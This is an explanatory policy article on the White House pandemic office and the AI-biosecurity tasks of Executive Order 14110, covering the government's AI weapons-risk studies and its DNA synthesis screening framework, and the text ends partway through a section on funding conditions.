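# The White House pandemic office and the AI-biosecurity tasks of Executive Order 14110

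## What was the pandemic office, and what did the AI order ask of it?

The Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) is a small office in the Executive Office of the President, the group of staff bodies that work directly for the president. Congress created it in December 2022, in the wake of COVID-19, to advise on pandemics and other biological threats. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave federal agencies a long set of instructions about artificial intelligence (AI). The pandemic office appears in Section 4.4, which dealt with the possibility that AI could help someone make a biological weapon or another weapon of mass destruction. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

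Under Section 4.4, OPPR was to receive two documents that others would write, and it had no task of its own. Summaries of the section sometimes overstate this role by counting OPPR among the bodies that agencies had to consult. OPPR was given a drafting job only a year later, in a separate presidential memorandum on AI and national security that is no longer in force.

### The office and its powers

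The PREVENT Pandemics Act, which became law on 29 December 2022 as part of that year's government spending bill, created OPPR. According to the Congressional Research Service's *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)*, the act was the first broad set of pandemic policy reforms after COVID-19 began, and most of it concerned Department of Health and Human Services programs. Congress placed OPPR in the Executive Office of the President rather than in that department.

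A single section of the U.S. Code, *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*, establishes the office and defines its role. The president appoints the director, without a Senate vote, and may add up to two associate directors. The director's primary job is to serve as the president's principal adviser on pandemic policy and to make recommendations on other biological threats that may affect national security. The director also coordinates the government's work, giving "strategic direction" to the heads of departments and helping to settle which agency does what. In consultation with the health secretary, the director leads work on the National Biodefense Strategy, the government's plan for dealing with biological threats. The office chairs an interdepartmental working group on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and the director has a seat on the National Security Council.

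These duties are broad, but OPPR has little power to enforce them. The statute does not let it regulate companies or overrule departments. Congress "authorized" other agencies to give the director information but did not require them to. The director may employ no more than 25 people, although departments can lend additional staff and the office can hire consultants. The office had 15 employees in 2024 and two in 2026, according to *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026), a news item from the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ).

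One part of the charter is relevant to AI, though it does not mention AI. The office's director must consult the national security adviser and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) about research and emerging technologies that could advance biosecurity. The office's director must also look for ways to use new technologies against biological threats. Congress framed both duties around technology's benefits, but the general duty to advise on biological threats is broad enough to include technology's dangers.

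The Biden White House opened the office in summer 2023 with Paul Friedrichs, a physician and retired Air Force major general, as its first director. It was only a few months old when Biden signed the AI order. That may be one reason the order relied on older and larger bodies, but this is an inference from the dates.

### Why the order singled out biology

The order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), opens with eight guiding principles and then assigns work to agencies, much of it with deadlines counted in days from signing. The first principle is that AI must be safe and secure, and biotechnology comes first in its list of pressing security risks. Section 4.4 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons".

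The reporting rules for AI companies in Section 4.2 reflected the same concern by setting a lower threshold for biological models. Biden told the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful models, and the order set interim thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations for most models, but 10²³, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the strings of letters that represent genes and proteins. Until the government had written its own testing guidance, companies also had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on whether a model lowered the barrier to biological weapons for people outside governments.

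Section 4.4 covers DNA because turning a computer design for a virus or toxin into a real one requires physical genetic material. Commercial suppliers make DNA or RNA to order from a sequence that a customer sends in. The order calls these products synthetic nucleic acids, and its stated reason for acting was that AI could substantially increase the risk of their misuse. Before shipping, a supplier can check the requested sequence and the customer's identity, which is known as synthesis screening. This check matters more if AI makes dangerous designs easier to produce, because it does not depend on how the customer got the design.

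### The tasks in Section 4.4

Part (a) of the section covers the size and nature of the risk from AI, and part (b) covers synthesis screening. The table lists each task and the bodies involved. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a technical agency within the Commerce Department.

| Task | Lead | Bodies the lead had to consult or work with | Recipient | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
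| (a)(i) Evaluate how people could misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN threats, and report with recommendations | Homeland Security | Energy; OSTP | The president | 27 April 2024 (180 days) |
| (a)(ii) Contract with the National Academies for a study of AI and biosecurity | Defense | National security adviser; OSTP | Defense; national security adviser; **OPPR**; OSTP; chair of the Chief Data Officer Council | Contract: 27 February 2024 (120 days). Study: no date |
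| (b)(i) Establish a framework to encourage synthesis screening | OSTP | State; Defense; Attorney General; Commerce; Health and Human Services; Energy; Homeland Security; Director of National Intelligence | None named | 27 April 2024 (180 days) |
| (b)(ii) Begin work with industry on technical standards for screening | Commerce, through NIST | OSTP (coordination); State; Health and Human Services | None named; for possible use by sellers | 27 April 2024 (180 days) |
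| (b)(iii) Make federal research money conditional on buying from sellers that follow the framework | All agencies that fund life-sciences research | National security adviser and OSTP coordinate the review | None named | 26 October 2024 (180 days after the framework) |
| (b)(iv)(A) Develop a framework for stress-testing sellers' screening | Homeland Security | Other agencies, at the secretary's discretion | None named | 26 October 2024 (180 days after the framework) |
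| (b)(iv)(B) Report each year on the results of those tests | Homeland Security | Other agencies, at the secretary's discretion | National security adviser; **OPPR**; OSTP | Yearly, once the testing framework exists |

The two October dates depend on when OSTP issued the screening framework, because the 180 days for the funding condition and for the stress-testing framework both ran from then. OSTP issued it on 29 April 2024, two days after its deadline.

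Neither of the documents meant for OPPR had a fixed due date. Under (a)(ii), the Defense Department had 120 days to contract with the National Academies, a private body that advises the government on science, but the order set no date for the study itself. The annual report on screening tests had no fixed starting date because Homeland Security first had to develop the framework for the tests. If the department had met its October 2024 deadline for the framework and then reported after a full year of testing, OPPR would have received the first report in October 2025, about nine months after Trump revoked the order.

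### OPPR as a recipient

The order mentions OPPR in only two places, both times naming its director as a recipient. In (a)(ii), Biden directed the Secretary of Defense to contract for a study "in consultation with" the national security adviser and the director of OSTP. The same sentence lists five officials to whom the National Academies were to submit the study. A reader could mistake OPPR for a consulted body because the national security adviser and the OSTP director are on both lists, but the OPPR director is only on the list of recipients. In (b)(iv)(B), Homeland Security was to "submit an annual report" to three officials, including the director of OPPR.

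The order does not define consultation, and how much it means in practice varies with the people involved. It does at least give the consulted official a claim to be heard while the work can still change, whereas a recipient gets only the finished document. For the National Academies study, consultation meant a chance to help shape the contract, including the study's questions and scope.

Those answers were still relevant to OPPR's work. The order required the study to assess how AI could increase biosecurity risks, including the risk from generative models trained on biological data, and how AI could reduce them. It also had to consider the security implications of training AI on data that the government owns or pays for, especially data on pathogens. That explains why the chair of the Chief Data Officer Council, which handles federal data policy, was to get a copy. Homeland Security's annual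 report was to include any recommendations for better screening. Receiving both documents fits OPPR's charter, which gives it the job of advising the president on biological threats. But the order did not tell OPPR to do anything with them, such as reply to the recommendations or draw up a plan. The charter also lets the director contract for studies at the president's request, so Biden could have given OPPR the National Academies contract, but he gave it to the Defense Department.

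Other bodies had far more to do. OSTP led the work on the screening framework, had a consulting role in the CBRN evaluation and the study contract, and coordinated with NIST on standards. It also shared responsibility with the national security adviser for keeping the funding rules consistent between agencies. The Department of Energy had a consulting role in the CBRN evaluation and the screening framework, and the order listed its specialists among the experts Homeland Security should approach. Health and Human Services had a consulting role in the framework and the standards work and, as a large funder of biomedical research, had to apply the funding condition to its own grants.

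The order's other provisions on biological risk don't mention OPPR either. Section 4.1 directed NIST to start work on benchmarks for AI capabilities that could cause harm, with biosecurity as one example, and directed the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether AI outputs could pose biological threats. Section 4.7 required the Chief Data Officer Council to write guidelines for security reviews of federal data that could aid the development of CBRN weapons. Section 12 set up a White House AI Council to coordinate work under the order. It lists 28 members besides the chair, including the heads of OSTP and the National Science Foundation and the Secretary of Agriculture, but not the director of OPPR. The chair could invite the heads of other offices, so the director may have attended as a guest.

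### What the office did outside the text

The order's formal wording is a poor guide to who took part in the work, and OPPR could have been involved in several ways. Its director sat on the National Security Council, whose staff work under the national security adviser. OSTP could consult any other agency it thought relevant on the screening framework, and Homeland Security could do the same for the stress tests. OPPR's biosecurity working group already included Homeland Security, Defense, and Health and Human Services, and it was free to discuss AI.

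There is little public record of what OPPR did with these openings. In *COVID–19 and Public Health Preparedness and Response*, an executive order of 12 April 2024, Biden wrote that OPPR was "playing a critical role" in pandemic preparedness and that it helped agencies to coordinate and communicate. The order, issued about two weeks before the screening framework, abolished the post of COVID-19 response coordinator and moved its duties to the OPPR director. It does not mention AI or synthetic DNA. In January 2025 the outgoing White House published a long account of its pandemic work, and the chapter on current threats is about avian flu, mpox, Marburg virus and measles. This suggests that the administration focused on these diseases in 2024, and an office of 15 people following a bird flu outbreak in dairy cattle would have had limited time for DNA sellers.

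In 2024 the Office of Science and Technology Policy also issued new rules for dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate biological research whose results someone could use to cause harm. It issued them even though they carried out a directive in the National Biodefense Strategy, on which OPPR has a statutory duty to lead. OPPR may well have commented on drafts of those rules or of the screening framework, as White House offices commonly do for one another. Such comments rarely become public, so their absence from the published documents doesn't show whether OPPR made any.

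### The guidance task of October 2024

OPPR's larger assignment came from a different part of the AI order, Section 4.8, which called for a proposed memorandum on AI and national security within 270 days, by 26 July 2024. Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also known as NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. Section 4.8 was mainly about military and intelligence uses of AI and did not mention biology, but the memorandum included a group of tasks to reduce chemical and biological risks from AI. Biden addressed the memorandum to the director of OPPR along with the cabinet secretaries and intelligence chiefs.

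Most of the tasks in that group went to other agencies. The Energy and Homeland Security departments and the AI Safety Institute, a testing body within NIST, were to plan classified tests of whether advanced models could help with chemical or biological attacks. The National Science Foundation was to bring universities and scientific publishers together to agree on voluntary standards for publishing computational models in biology and chemistry. OPPR shared the last task with OSTP and the National Security Council staff, which was to develop guidance within 540 days, by 17 April 2026, on the benefits and risks of *in silico* research in biology and chemistry. This is research done entirely on a computer, such as designing a protein or predicting how a mutation would change a virus. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National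 Security Memorandum* (2024) also lists the task but mentions only biology.

OPPR shared responsibility for writing this guidance and had to consult others. The subject was difficult because oversight of risky biology has developed around physical things, such as dangerous pathogens, laboratories, and experiments that change what a virus can do. Computational work can produce a hazardous design without any of these, and the same methods help researchers develop vaccines and drugs. The 540-day deadline was the longest among the memorandum's chemical and biological tasks. The guidance would not have bound anyone by itself, and the memorandum did not require the three offices to publish it.

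There is no public sign that they ever issued it. Biden had wanted the guidance to build on the 2024 rules for dual-use research, which were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. One day earlier, Trump signed an order that gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace those rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The new policy was therefore due in early September 2025 but did not appear until 20 July 2026. When the guidance fell due in April 2026, the old policy was still waiting to be replaced.

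The memorandum lasted only seven weeks beyond the deadline. Revoking the AI order in January 2025 had not by itself cancelled it, because it was a separate document. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". A fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called Biden's memorandum outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and for dependence on single vendors. That complaint was about how the armed forces buy and use AI, which is also what the replacement mostly covers. The replacement's public text has no task on biology and is not addressed to OPPR or Health and Human Services, but it provides for a classified annex, whose contents are unknown. OPPR's legal basis was unaffected, because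 a memorandum cannot repeal a statute, and a copy of the U.S. Code checked for updates on 20 May 2026 still has the office's duties and its limit of 25 employees.

The July 2026 research policy touches on the subject that the guidance was meant to cover. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) does not prohibit purely computational work, even when it designs new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The policy applies once a researcher proposes to create or modify the agent in a laboratory and the result would count as dangerous or potentially dangerous research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that the policy alludes to the risks of AI without calling for a ban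 on its use in hazardous projects. Researchers can learn from the policy where the funding prohibition stops, but they get little guidance on how to handle a dangerous design that stays on a computer, which was the harder half of what Biden had asked the three offices to write. The policy assigns the monitoring of AI and biology to an interagency group that OSTP is to convene.

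## Which studies and tests of AI's weapons risk were delivered?

Both studies that Biden ordered in Section 4.4 became public, but the guidance on computational biology never did. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sent him its CBRN report in April 2024. The National Academies published their study of AI and biosecurity in March 2025, about two months after Trump revoked the order. Agencies also carried out at least part of three related tasks from other sections of the order, on tests of AI models, reports from AI developers and security reviews of government data.

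### The Homeland Security report

Homeland Security's report to the president was due on Saturday, 27 April 2024. The following Monday, DHS (2024) announced that it had submitted the report but did not say on which day. The White House said at the same time that agencies had completed every 180-day task on schedule. The public could read only selected excerpts of the report at that point, according to the ABC News story *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors* (Barr, 2024).

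The full 24-page text came out about eight weeks later. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, gives the date as Friday 21 June 2024, while Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) gives Monday 24 June. Presidential advisers had apparently suggested the release, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*.

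The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the report. Alejandro Mayorkas, the Homeland Security secretary, said in it that the office had worked with the Energy Department, private AI laboratories, academics and outside evaluators of AI models, the groups the order had told the department to approach. News coverage describes a review based on expert advice and mentions no new experiments on particular models. The White House also referred to an "in-depth study" by Homeland Security, the Energy Department and OSTP on AI misuse. It gave no details, but this was presumably the evaluation behind the report.

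The weapons office concluded that widely available AI tools could make it easier for people to learn how to develop and deliver chemical and biological weapons. It still regarded access to a laboratory as an obstacle, according to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). But it warned that "cloud labs", where customers run experiments remotely, could let someone make weapon components anonymously. It also argued that weaknesses in existing U.S. rules on biological and chemical security, combined with wider use of AI, could lead to accidents as well as attacks.

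The office was more measured about the specialised models of the time. According to Axios' *DHS* (2024), it considered some chemical and biological models unreliable because they had high failure rates, produced false results or relied on doubtful data, but it expected them to become more accurate. The order had also asked about AI's benefits, and the office suggested using it to trace an attack to its source, monitor compliance with weapons treaties and spot signs of an attack in advance.

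The office's recommendations covered most stages of a model's life. It wanted criteria for keeping sensitive training data, such as genetic sequences linked to toxicity, out of public databases. It called for detailed practices for releasing source code and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It also proposed a standard framework under which outside experts would test models before release and developers would report hazards afterwards. People seeking high-risk tools or services would have their identities checked, and biological laboratories would consider naming an official to oversee the step from digital design to physical material.

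One of the weapons office's recommendations was to add AI-related CBRN risks to the implementation plan for the National Biodefense Strategy. This fell within OPPR's area, although the order gave OPPR no part in the report.

### Advice on regulating models

The White House had asked in the order for an assessment of which types of AI model posed CBRN risks and for advice on "regulating or overseeing" them, including requirements for safety evaluations and guardrails. The weapons office covered the types reasonably well, discussing large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots), models built specifically for biology or chemistry, and tools for designing biological molecules or planning chemical syntheses.

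The office's recommendations dealt much more with oversight than with regulation. FedScoop reported that the office saw the country's lack of an "overarching legal or regulatory framework" for overseeing AI research and development as a major problem. It suggested applying existing law, including the rules on exports, intellectual property and foreign investment, and building agreement among agencies. News accounts of the recommendations mention no licensing system or request for new legislation. Much of the advice extended the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies had made to the White House in 2023.

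The proposals for safety evaluations also lacked the detail a regulator would need. The office recommended standard sets of questions for LLMs, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses", but FedScoop found it unclear what this would involve. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, told FedScoop that the leading AI companies all wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job". Many of her office's recommendations asked someone to develop guidance later, which suggests that the office was not sure either.

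So the report met the literal request, since the order allowed advice on overseeing models instead of regulating them. It listed sensible policy areas for Biden but included no draft requirement that an agency could adopt. A department spokesperson told Nextgov that the office would explore how to carry out the recommendations through existing coordination groups. Biden's October 2024 memorandum included two similar tasks, on classified testing of models and on standards for publishing them, and the report may have contributed to these.

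### The National Academies study

The Defense Department had until 27 February 2024 to contract for the second study. In April, the White House said agencies had finished every 120-day task on time, which would include the contract. The resulting National Academies book, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), acknowledges support under an Army Research Office contract. If that contract's number follows the usual federal format, the contract dates from fiscal year 2023, which ended a month before Biden signed the order. The department therefore probably added the study to an existing agreement.

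Biden had set a deadline for the study contract but none for the study itself. Officials from the Defense Department, the National Security Council and OSTP briefed the study committee on 21 June 2024 and asked for a balanced account of benefits and risks. OPPR did not present. The committee held three public meetings between August and October 2024 and published the study in March 2025. By then the instruction to send it to OPPR and four other recipients had lapsed with the order, but the Academies put it online for anyone to read.

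The committee's assignment was narrower than Biden's request, which covered AI in general. It had to focus on models trained on biological data, and on whether they could help someone design a transmissible agent that could cause an epidemic or pandemic. According to the National Academies' introduction, the committee left out general chatbots such as ChatGPT, except as a possible future interface to biological software. It also used no classified information and did not attempt a threat assessment, which would have required evidence about who might want to carry out an attack.

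The study covered specialised biological models, on which little had been published because most earlier risk assessments had looked at general chatbots. Leaving out chatbots made it less complete, since a chatbot might help a novice with practical steps that a protein-design program does not address. The order therefore produced no public study of general-purpose models as thorough as the one on biological models.

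### What biological AI models could and could not design

The National Academies committee considered three harmful uses, in order of difficulty. The easiest was designing a molecule such as a toxin. The committee concluded that existing models could do this, and that a redesigned toxin might get past DNA sellers' checks. It expected any harm to be local, because a toxin does not reproduce or spread from person to person.

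The second use was making an existing pathogen more dangerous. The committee thought models might predict some specific features related to virulence, the severity of the disease that a pathogen causes. But the models had too little data, and the traits depended on complicated interactions between the pathogen, its host and evolution. The committee concluded that no available model could carry out the third use, designing a new virus from scratch, and that no known dataset could train one to do it. It also judged that this capability would increase pandemic risk the most.

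Comparing viruses with proteins shows why data mattered so much to this argument. The AI model AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from about 200,000 structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment. Scientists have far more raw data on some viruses. The National Academies point out that one repository held more than 15 million genome sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19, but researchers had measured how well the variant escaped antibodies for only a small fraction of them. Without such measurements, a model can learn what viral genomes look like but has little basis for predicting how the viruses behave.

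The committee's other reason for caution about the threat was that someone would still have to physically build and test any design, which takes equipment and skill. Biological AI models did not remove that difficulty, but the committee thought better automated laboratories could reduce it.

Later work has at least partly overtaken the study's finding that no AI model could design a new virus. Its claim about missing data is also out of date, at least for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). In September 2025, six months after the study came out, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University announced that they had used AI to write complete phage genomes. Most of the designs failed, but some produced working viruses in the laboratory. The team started from a known phage, so it is debatable whether the designs count as "from scratch".

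The committee's narrower conclusion was about agents that could spread and cause an epidemic. The phage work does not refute it, because these viruses do not infect people and their designers did not have to predict how a disease would behave in the human body. The finding on toxins has held up better. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* cites a similar concern from NIST, that current screening tools might fail to detect dangerous DNA sequences designed by AI.

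### Recommendations on monitoring and data

The committee did not expect its technical findings to last, so it recommended that the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute keep checking what data and models were available. It called its approach an "if-then" strategy. If a particular dataset appeared, officials would watch for a related capability, and if that capability appeared, they would assess the risk. One of the committee's examples was a model that could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate. The phage designs came close to that description within six months, although the method failed most of the time and so was not very predictable.

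Unlike a fixed limit on research, this strategy doesn't require officials to guess years ahead what a model will be able to do. But it depends on someone monitoring continuously and having the authority to act on the results. The committee named two bodies to do the monitoring but left them to work out the thresholds.

Most of the National Academies' advice on data was about producing more of it. They urged federal agencies to fund public datasets suited to training AI, to treat biological databases as strategic assets, and to keep reliable records of where data came from. They also proposed exploring central repositories through an existing government program that gives researchers access to AI resources. Better data would help scientists develop vaccines and drugs and detect outbreaks.

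Biden had also asked about the security risks of training AI on government data. The committee's formal recommendations on data address quality and access more than secrecy, whereas Homeland Security had recommended keeping some sequence data out of public training sets. An agency could follow both by publishing most data and withholding a small, dangerous part, but neither body settled which data to withhold. That is hard to decide because the measurements that would help a vaccine designer predict how a virus will change are also the ones the committee wanted officials to watch as a warning sign.

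### The Energy Department's tests

The Energy Department runs the laboratories that design U.S. nuclear weapons. Section 4.1(b) of the order gave it until 26 July 2024 to plan and develop tools for evaluating AI models, and testbeds, which are facilities for running those evaluations. At a minimum, the tools had to cover nuclear, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure and energy-security threats. The department also had to develop guardrails to reduce these risks.

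In a July 2024 fact sheet, the White House said that this task and every other 270-day task had been completed on schedule. In October it added that the department had "already used" the tools to test the risk that models posed to nuclear security, but it published no results and mentioned no biological tests. The department may have run some in secret, but that same month Biden told it to set up a pilot project for classified tests of chemical and biological risks. This suggests that the nuclear work was further along, even though the order had emphasized biology.

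### Reports from AI developers

To carry out the order's reporting requirement for companies, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent AI developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. It used the president's powers under the Defense Production Act. By October, according to the White House, companies had told the department about their safety tests, their plans to train powerful models and the large computing clusters they owned. Such answers are confidential by law, so the public cannot tell what companies disclosed about biological weapons.

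A protein model called ESM3 shows how much the lower threshold for biological models mattered. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, announced it in June 2024 and reported that training the largest version had taken about 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations. The company trained it on protein sequences, together with data on the proteins' structure and function. Dividing by each of the order's two thresholds gives:

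- for models trained mainly on biological sequences: 1.07 × 10²⁴ ÷ 10²³ = 10.7, or almost eleven times the threshold
- for all other models: 1.07 × 10²⁴ ÷ 10²⁶ = 0.0107, or about 1 percent of the threshold

ESM3's training therefore used far more computing power than was needed to trigger the reporting requirement if its data counted as primarily biological sequences, and far less otherwise. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, since a small model trained on hazardous data could be riskier than a large one. But regulators can measure computing power before anyone has tested the model.

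Commerce left the 10²³ threshold for biological models out of its proposed permanent rule, published on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would have required companies to notify the department every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations planned for the next six months, and then to answer questions about security and test results. In the accompanying explanation, Commerce acknowledged the lower threshold but left biological models to "a separate survey", for which it gave no date. The order's interim thresholds remained in force until Commerce replaced them, so the department had postponed the issue without formally dropping the lower threshold.

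Because of the omission, a company such as EvolutionaryScale would not have had to report anything about ESM3 under the proposed text. Commerce noted that the general threshold was higher than the computing power behind "all or virtually all models in use", and it estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or computing clusters. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI policy documents.

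### Security reviews of federal data

The last related task, in Section 4.7, required the Chief Data Officer Council to write guidelines by 26 July 2024 for security reviews of the government's own data. Agencies then had 180 days to review their data inventories and deal with the most serious risks, such as someone using the data to train an AI system.

The council's chair, Kirsten Dalboe, reported on 30 December that it had developed "initial AI Security Guidelines" and submitted them to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, "for further action" (*CDO Council 2024 Review*, Dalboe 2024). She did not mention the order or say when the guidelines were submitted, but they are very probably the ones that Biden had requested. The council lapsed in December, and OMB revived it in January 2025, according to FedScoop's *White House finalizes OPEN Government Data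 Act guidance, restarts CDO Council*.

There is no sign that agencies completed the reviews. If the council finished the guidelines exactly on time, the reviews were due on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump revoked the order.

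## Were the DNA-screening tasks completed?

Federal agencies had completed two of the four DNA-screening tasks and part of the other two when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. OSTP had issued the screening framework, and NIST had begun working with industry on standards. At least two funding agencies had told researchers to buy only from sellers that follow the framework, but OSTP had given researchers until April 2025 to comply. Homeland Security had an "initial framework" for testing sellers' checks, and its first annual report to OPPR and two other recipients was not yet due.

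### Why an AI order covered DNA purchases

Executive Order 14110 covered DNA because sellers can check a purchase before a computer design becomes physical material. In its framework, OSTP (2024) called synthetic nucleic acids "a critical control point" where industry could reduce the risk of misuse.

The case for screening predates concern about AI. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* notes that in 2018 the National Academies ranked the re-creation of known pathogens among the most pressing biodefense risks. The center treats harmful AI designs as a future concern.

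Companies and the government had also been working on screening for years, according to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025). In 2009 the five companies with most of the gene synthesis capacity at the time formed an industry group and agreed on a common screening protocol. The Department of Health and Human Services published its first guidance for sellers in 2010 and a broader version on 13 October 2023. The department explained in the Federal Register (2023) that it broadened the guidance partly because more laboratories now had benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA or RNA on the customer's own premises.

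All of this was voluntary. Biden signed the AI order 17 days after the new guidance came out, and the order's main addition was to tie screening to federal research money.

### How an order passes through the framework

A university biologist who wants to spend a federal grant on a gene for a vaccine project must first choose a seller that has signed a statement attesting that it follows the framework. The seller can post this statement on its website or give it to the buyer and the funding agency. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2024) suggests checking the seller's website as one way for buyers to comply. The center also keeps a public list of sellers that have attested.

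The biologist then sends in the sequence, and the seller checks who is ordering. The order form must have a place for customers to declare a sequence of concern, and the seller also checks the sequence itself. Its software compares each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of a DNA or RNA sequence, with a database. A stretch is a sequence of concern if its closest match is a pathogen or toxin on the government's control lists, unless an unregulated organism has the same sequence.

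If the software finds nothing, the seller can fill the order. A match requires the seller to look more closely at the customer, but it isn't evidence of wrongdoing, because vaccine researchers often need parts of dangerous viruses. The seller has to confirm that the biologist belongs to a genuine institution and has a legitimate use for the material. It also checks the institution's legal standing and asks whether the biologist will pass the material on to anyone else. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists some warning signs from the government's guidance, such as a proposed use that doesn't fit the customer's job.

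A seller that still has doubts should refuse the order and report it, in most cases to a field office of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), each of which has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction. The seller keeps its screening records for at least three years, including its reasons for approving any customer whose order it flagged. It must also protect customers' data and any database of dangerous sequences from theft.

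OSTP applied these rules to federally funded life-sciences research and to all types of synthetic DNA and RNA. It defined sellers to include contract research companies, cloud labs and university facilities that make DNA for other researchers. Companies that sell benchtop synthesizers had to check their customers too. The head of a funding agency could grant an exception for a health or national security priority after consulting OSTP and the FBI.

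### The September 2024 revision and the 2026 phase

OSTP revised the framework in September 2024, about a month before the funding condition was due. The list of changes on the web page for OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) has four items:

- Researchers and institutions with federal funding got a grace period until April 2025.
- Sellers had to assess the identity of every customer, and to verify legitimacy when an order contained a sequence of concern.
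- Sellers could exempt sequences that met the definition but posed no known risk of disease or toxicity.
- Someone with authority to speak for the company had to sign the attestation, and the company had to update it by 1 January each year.

A company that stopped following the framework also had to tell its federally funded customers within 72 hours, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

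The changes made the framework easier to follow. Without the exemption, for example, sellers would have had to investigate customers over sequences that nobody considered dangerous. The grace period affected the order's timetable most, because it moved the date for buyers from 26 October 2024 to 26 April 2025.

OSTP had planned a stricter phase from the start. It was to begin on 13 October 2026, three years after the health department's guidance.

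| | First phase | Planned from 13 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each stretch checked | 200 nucleotides | 50 nucleotides |
| Sequences of concern | Closest match is a regulated pathogen or toxin | Also other sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity |
| Unit of screening | The order | A customer's orders taken together |
| Benchtop synthesizers | The manufacturer checks the customer | The machine also checks the sequence |

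The wider definition was the most difficult change. A list of regulated organisms is easy to check, but many of their genes are harmless, and some hazardous genes come from unlisted organisms. Participants in EBRC's workshops favored judging a sequence by its function but expected that to be hard to standardize. The first phase therefore dealt mainly with known threats and was less suited to AI-redesigned toxins, which the National Academies later warned might get past sellers' checks.

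### Was the framework complete?

OSTP's two-day delay in issuing the framework was only a weekend, since the deadline fell on a Saturday.

The framework's content only partly matched Biden's instructions. He had asked for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening and told OSTP to settle on standard methods for checking how well it worked. OSTP instead let sellers choose their own software and told them to apply NIST's standards "where available". It said it would keep exploring verification, including independent audits. Biden had also asked for a way to keep identifying new sequences that could threaten national security. OSTP offered three criteria that "may inform" decisions about which sequences qualify: scientific evidence of harm, how widely people know what the sequence does, and how easily someone could misuse it. It left those decisions to a group of agencies that would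 review the framework about every two years.

Some of this was unavoidable in 180 days, since NIST had not yet written the standards. But it left the framework much stronger on what sellers should do than on how to verify that they had done it.

### What NIST and the consortium produced

NIST only had to begin working with industry by the same April deadline. It signed a cooperative agreement with EBRC, which held six two-hour online workshops between April and August 2024 and a two-day meeting in Bethesda, Maryland, in September. DNA sellers, makers of screening software, researchers and officials took part. The planning committee included staff from NIST, the health department and several companies, but nobody from OPPR.

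The work had produced three main results by January 2025. NIST drafted a guide to the information a seller could collect and the steps it could take before attesting. It also built a set of test sequences so that sellers could check whether their software met the framework's basic standard. EBRC published a report recommending practices for managing databases, checking customers and reporting suspicious orders.

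NIST used the test set to compare existing screening tools. It sent the sequences to the tools' developers without revealing which ones it had classed as concerning. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues reported that every tool caught more than 95 percent of the concerning sequences and that overall accuracy was above 97 percent. Most disagreements involved a single tool, and the researchers traced them to different definitions of a sequence of concern or different search methods.

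This is good evidence that the available tools could do the basic task. It does not show that every seller used one properly, and the test did not cover customer checks. The test sequences reflected the recommendations of the time, so the results don't apply to the stricter 2026 rules. NIST later began developing a revised set for the 50-nucleotide standard.

NIST did not release the test set until 21 May 2025, four months after Trump revoked the order, although it had last modified the data in August 2024, according to its catalog entry (NIST, 2025). The guide for sellers was still a draft in January 2025. Participants had not agreed on whether the industry should share one database of concerning sequences, because it was unclear who would choose its contents, pay for it and keep it secure.

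The order required NIST only to start the work by the deadline, and NIST did. Biden wanted the work to produce specifications, database practices, technical guides and ways to check that sellers conform. By the time the order was revoked, there was a draft or a set of recommendations for most of these, but no finished standard.

### Did agencies set the funding condition?

The third task, the funding condition due by 26 October 2024, had the most direct effect on researchers. In April 2024 the White House said agencies would apply it to grantees "starting 180 days after the framework is announced". In its October fact sheet, it said they would do so "starting in 2025".

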